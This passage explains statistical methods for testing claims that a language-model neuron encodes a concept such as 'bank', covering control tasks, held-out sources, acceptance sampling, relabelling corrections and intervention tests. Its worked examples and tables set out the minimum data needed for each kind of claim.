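*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives. It takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions.

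Luck is one alternative explanation for a neuron's high score, and fresh sentences are a good way to test for it. The researcher might use 800 sentences for the search, 100 of each kind, and keep another 400 for confirmation. On the second set, an unrelated neuron would score above 0.55 less than 5% of the time. If she tests her 20 best candidates instead of one, she needs a threshold of about 0.58 to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. She should report the score from the fresh sentences even for a neuron that clearly responds to banks.

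### Arbitrary labels as a control

New sentences don't help if they share an accidental pattern with the old ones. Researchers can use a control task to measure how much a probe can gain from patterns unrelated to the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

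| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. The comparison also changes what the layers of ELMo seem to represent. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes words easier to recognise.

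Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding than the shuffled labels that Abdelwahab and colleagues used for the concept of ambition. It gives each word a consistent but meaningless label, so it measures how well a probe can perform using word identity alone.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one fixed label, so no word is ambiguous and the task may be trivial and unlike natural language. Hewitt and Liang assume that accuracy on the control task reflects only the probe, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that this accuracy drops substantially when the probed model has random weights, so it must depend on the model too. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

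Labels for individual words don't work for a dataset that contrasts "river bank" with "high-street bank", because both sides contain the word "bank". Instead, the researcher can give all sentences from the same page the same arbitrary label and repeat the search. The result shows how easily a neuron can match a set of pages instead of a concept.

Suppose her 200 sentences come from 20 pages, ten on each side, and each neuron responds to a page's subject about equally throughout the page. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten pages rank highest, so if the rankings are random, about two of the 414,720 neurons will separate the two sides perfectly. New sentences from the same pages would seem to confirm the result, so she would need new pages to detect the error. With 40 pages, the expected number of neurons that separate the sides perfectly by chance falls to about 0.000003. Taking the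 200 sentences from 200 pages instead of 20 would therefore give much stronger evidence.

### How many sentences a new source needs

To test a transfer claim, the researcher holds out whole sources. She might use encyclopaedia articles, newspapers, novels and product reviews to find the neuron, and keep court judgments and text messages for the final test. Each source should supply the eight kinds of sentence in the same proportions, or its style becomes a cue for the label.

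The researcher also has to fix the activation cut-off before she looks at the new sources. A neuron could rank every sentence that mentions a bank above every sentence that doesn't in court judgments, but have lower activations there than in newspapers. Its AUC on court judgments would be 1, yet someone who used the newspaper cut-off to monitor court documents would miss many mentions of banks.

Suppose she wants to show that the neuron's recall in court judgments is at least 95%. If its recall were only 95%, the neuron would be active on all of n independent positives with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 positives without a miss are enough for 95% confidence. To show a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, she needs 299.

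The smaller test is cheap but harsh, because a neuron with a true recall of 99% would fail it almost half the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger sample is fairer:

| Positives tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if recall is 95% | Chance of passing if recall is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample of labels to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The inspector chooses the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one, and these risks determine the sample size. Acceptance sampling can take up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate, but its only result is a decision to accept or reject the batch.

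The researcher also needs a similar number of negatives from each new source, including ones with the word and with money, because a neuron that is active on everything would pass any test of recall.

These sample sizes assume independent sentences. Judgments repeat names and stock phrases, so 59 sentences from three cases about one failed bank could amount to little more than three observations. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole units, such as images instead of the boxes drawn within them. Here, the simplest solution is to take one sentence from each judgment.

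The same reasoning limits how many kinds of writing the claim can cover. If the neuron passes in all four of the sources she chose at random, the share of all sources in which it would pass could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. She would need it to pass in 59 out of 59 randomly chosen sources to show that the share is at least 95%. A claim about only the sources she tested is much easier to support.

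### Correcting the score by relabelling a sample

Hand-labelled sentences of chosen kinds don't show how the neuron performs on ordinary text, where most sentences are easy negatives. To measure that, the researcher might have a language model label 10,000 random sentences from court judgments, although this can introduce shared errors. She can then correct the neuron's scores without relabelling every sentence.

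She sorts the sentences into four cells by their label and by whether the neuron is active. Human annotators then relabel all the sentences in the small cells and a random sample from the large ones, without seeing the original labels or whether the neuron is active.

| Model's label | Neuron | Sentences | Relabelled | Actually positive | Estimated positives in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
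| positive | active | 800 | 200 | 180 | 720 |
| negative | active | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| positive | inactive | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| negative | inactive | 8,900 | 1,000 | 20 | 178 |

With the language model's labels, precision is 800/900 = 0.89 and recall is 800/1,000 = 0.80. After the correction, an estimated 760 of the 900 active sentences are positive, so precision is 0.84. The whole sample contains an estimated 1,038 positives, so recall is 760/1,038 = 0.73.

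The largest cell affects the recall estimate most, although its labels look the most accurate. If the annotators had relabelled only 100 of its sentences and found two positives, the 95% confidence interval for the cell's share of positives would run from 0.2% to 7.0%. Recall could then be from 0.51 to 0.86, even if the other three cells were known exactly. Relabelling 1,000 sentences narrows that range to 0.67 to 0.78. In their survey of dataset papers, Klie and colleagues found that the median sample for estimating an error rate was only 200, and they recommend at least 500.

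Annotators have to check a random sample of the sentences in each cell. If they check only the sentences that an error-detection method flags, they find more errors per hour but overestimate how common errors are. Estimates of the error rate in TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, have varied widely. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated 6.7%. Another group examined a smaller, biased sample and estimated around 50%. A third group inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. Klie and colleagues take this as a reason for larger samples, but sample size can't explain the first estimate. At the true rate, a random 300 examples would have contained about 70 errors, and the creators found about 20. They must have judged the labels more leniently, or their sample wasn't representative.

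### Data for a use claim

Two neurons with identical activations on every sentence would get identical scores on any concept dataset, even if only one of them affected the model's later layers. A claim that the model uses a neuron therefore needs an intervention as well as data.

The researcher still needs prompts in which the next word depends on the meaning of "bank", such as "After the merger, the bank was short of" and "After the flood, the bank was covered in". She swaps the neuron's activation between the two prompts, as Huang and colleagues did with years, and measures how much the probabilities of the next words change. She then does the same with at least 19 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer that have similar activations. If the bank neuron were no different from 19 others, it would have the largest effect only one time in 20.

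Prompts unrelated to banks are also useful. If changing the neuron disrupts predictions on these prompts just as much, its effect isn't specific to the concept. If changing it has no effect on any prompt, she has to repeat the test with a group of neurons and with random groups of the same size.

### Whether this is practical for thousands of concepts

The dataset described here has 800 sentences for the search and 400 for confirmation. Adding 181 positives and 181 negatives from each of two new sources brings the total to 1,924. If two annotators each label every sentence, at 30 seconds per label, they will need about 32 hours in total, not counting disputes or the relabelling. Finding sentences about banks that mention neither the word "bank" nor money may well take longer.

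That much labelling is reasonable for one concept but not for a survey of a whole model. Suau and colleagues had 1,641 concepts, which would take about 52,600 hours to label this way, or 26 years of full-time work. A researcher who wants to know where concepts lie in a network, or how many have expert units, needs this breadth, which even perfect data about "bank" won't provide.

She can learn how far to trust the quickly built datasets without building careful ones for all 1,641 concepts. She could pick 30 concepts at random, build careful datasets for them in about 960 hours, and use those to test the neurons that the quickly built datasets selected. If 24 of the 30 neurons pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate across the whole collection runs from 61% to 92%. With ten concepts and eight passes, it runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use. The selection must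 be random, because choosing easy concepts like "violin" or "earthquake" would make the quickly built datasets look better than they are. She can also use the careful datasets to test a labelling model before applying it to the remaining concepts.

Calibration gives the proportion of results from cheaper data that hold up, but it doesn't identify which ones, so a claim about a single neuron still needs its own data. Claims about whole models need many models, however good the sentences are. If the true correlation between expert counts and test scores were 0.5, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and more if several of them came from the same family.

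| Claim | Least data required |
|---|---|
| Separation | Accurate labels, and at least 100 fresh positives and 100 fresh negatives from new pages for scoring the chosen neuron |
| Encoding | The same, with all eight kinds of sentence in equal numbers, a written definition and two annotators per sentence |
| Use | Prompts whose next word depends on the concept, with interventions on the neuron and on at least 19 comparison neurons |
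| Transfer | For each new source, 59 positives without a miss or 181 with up to four, and as many negatives, each from a different document |
| Model-level | About 30 models that played no part in choosing the threshold, all tested on the same sentences and tasks |
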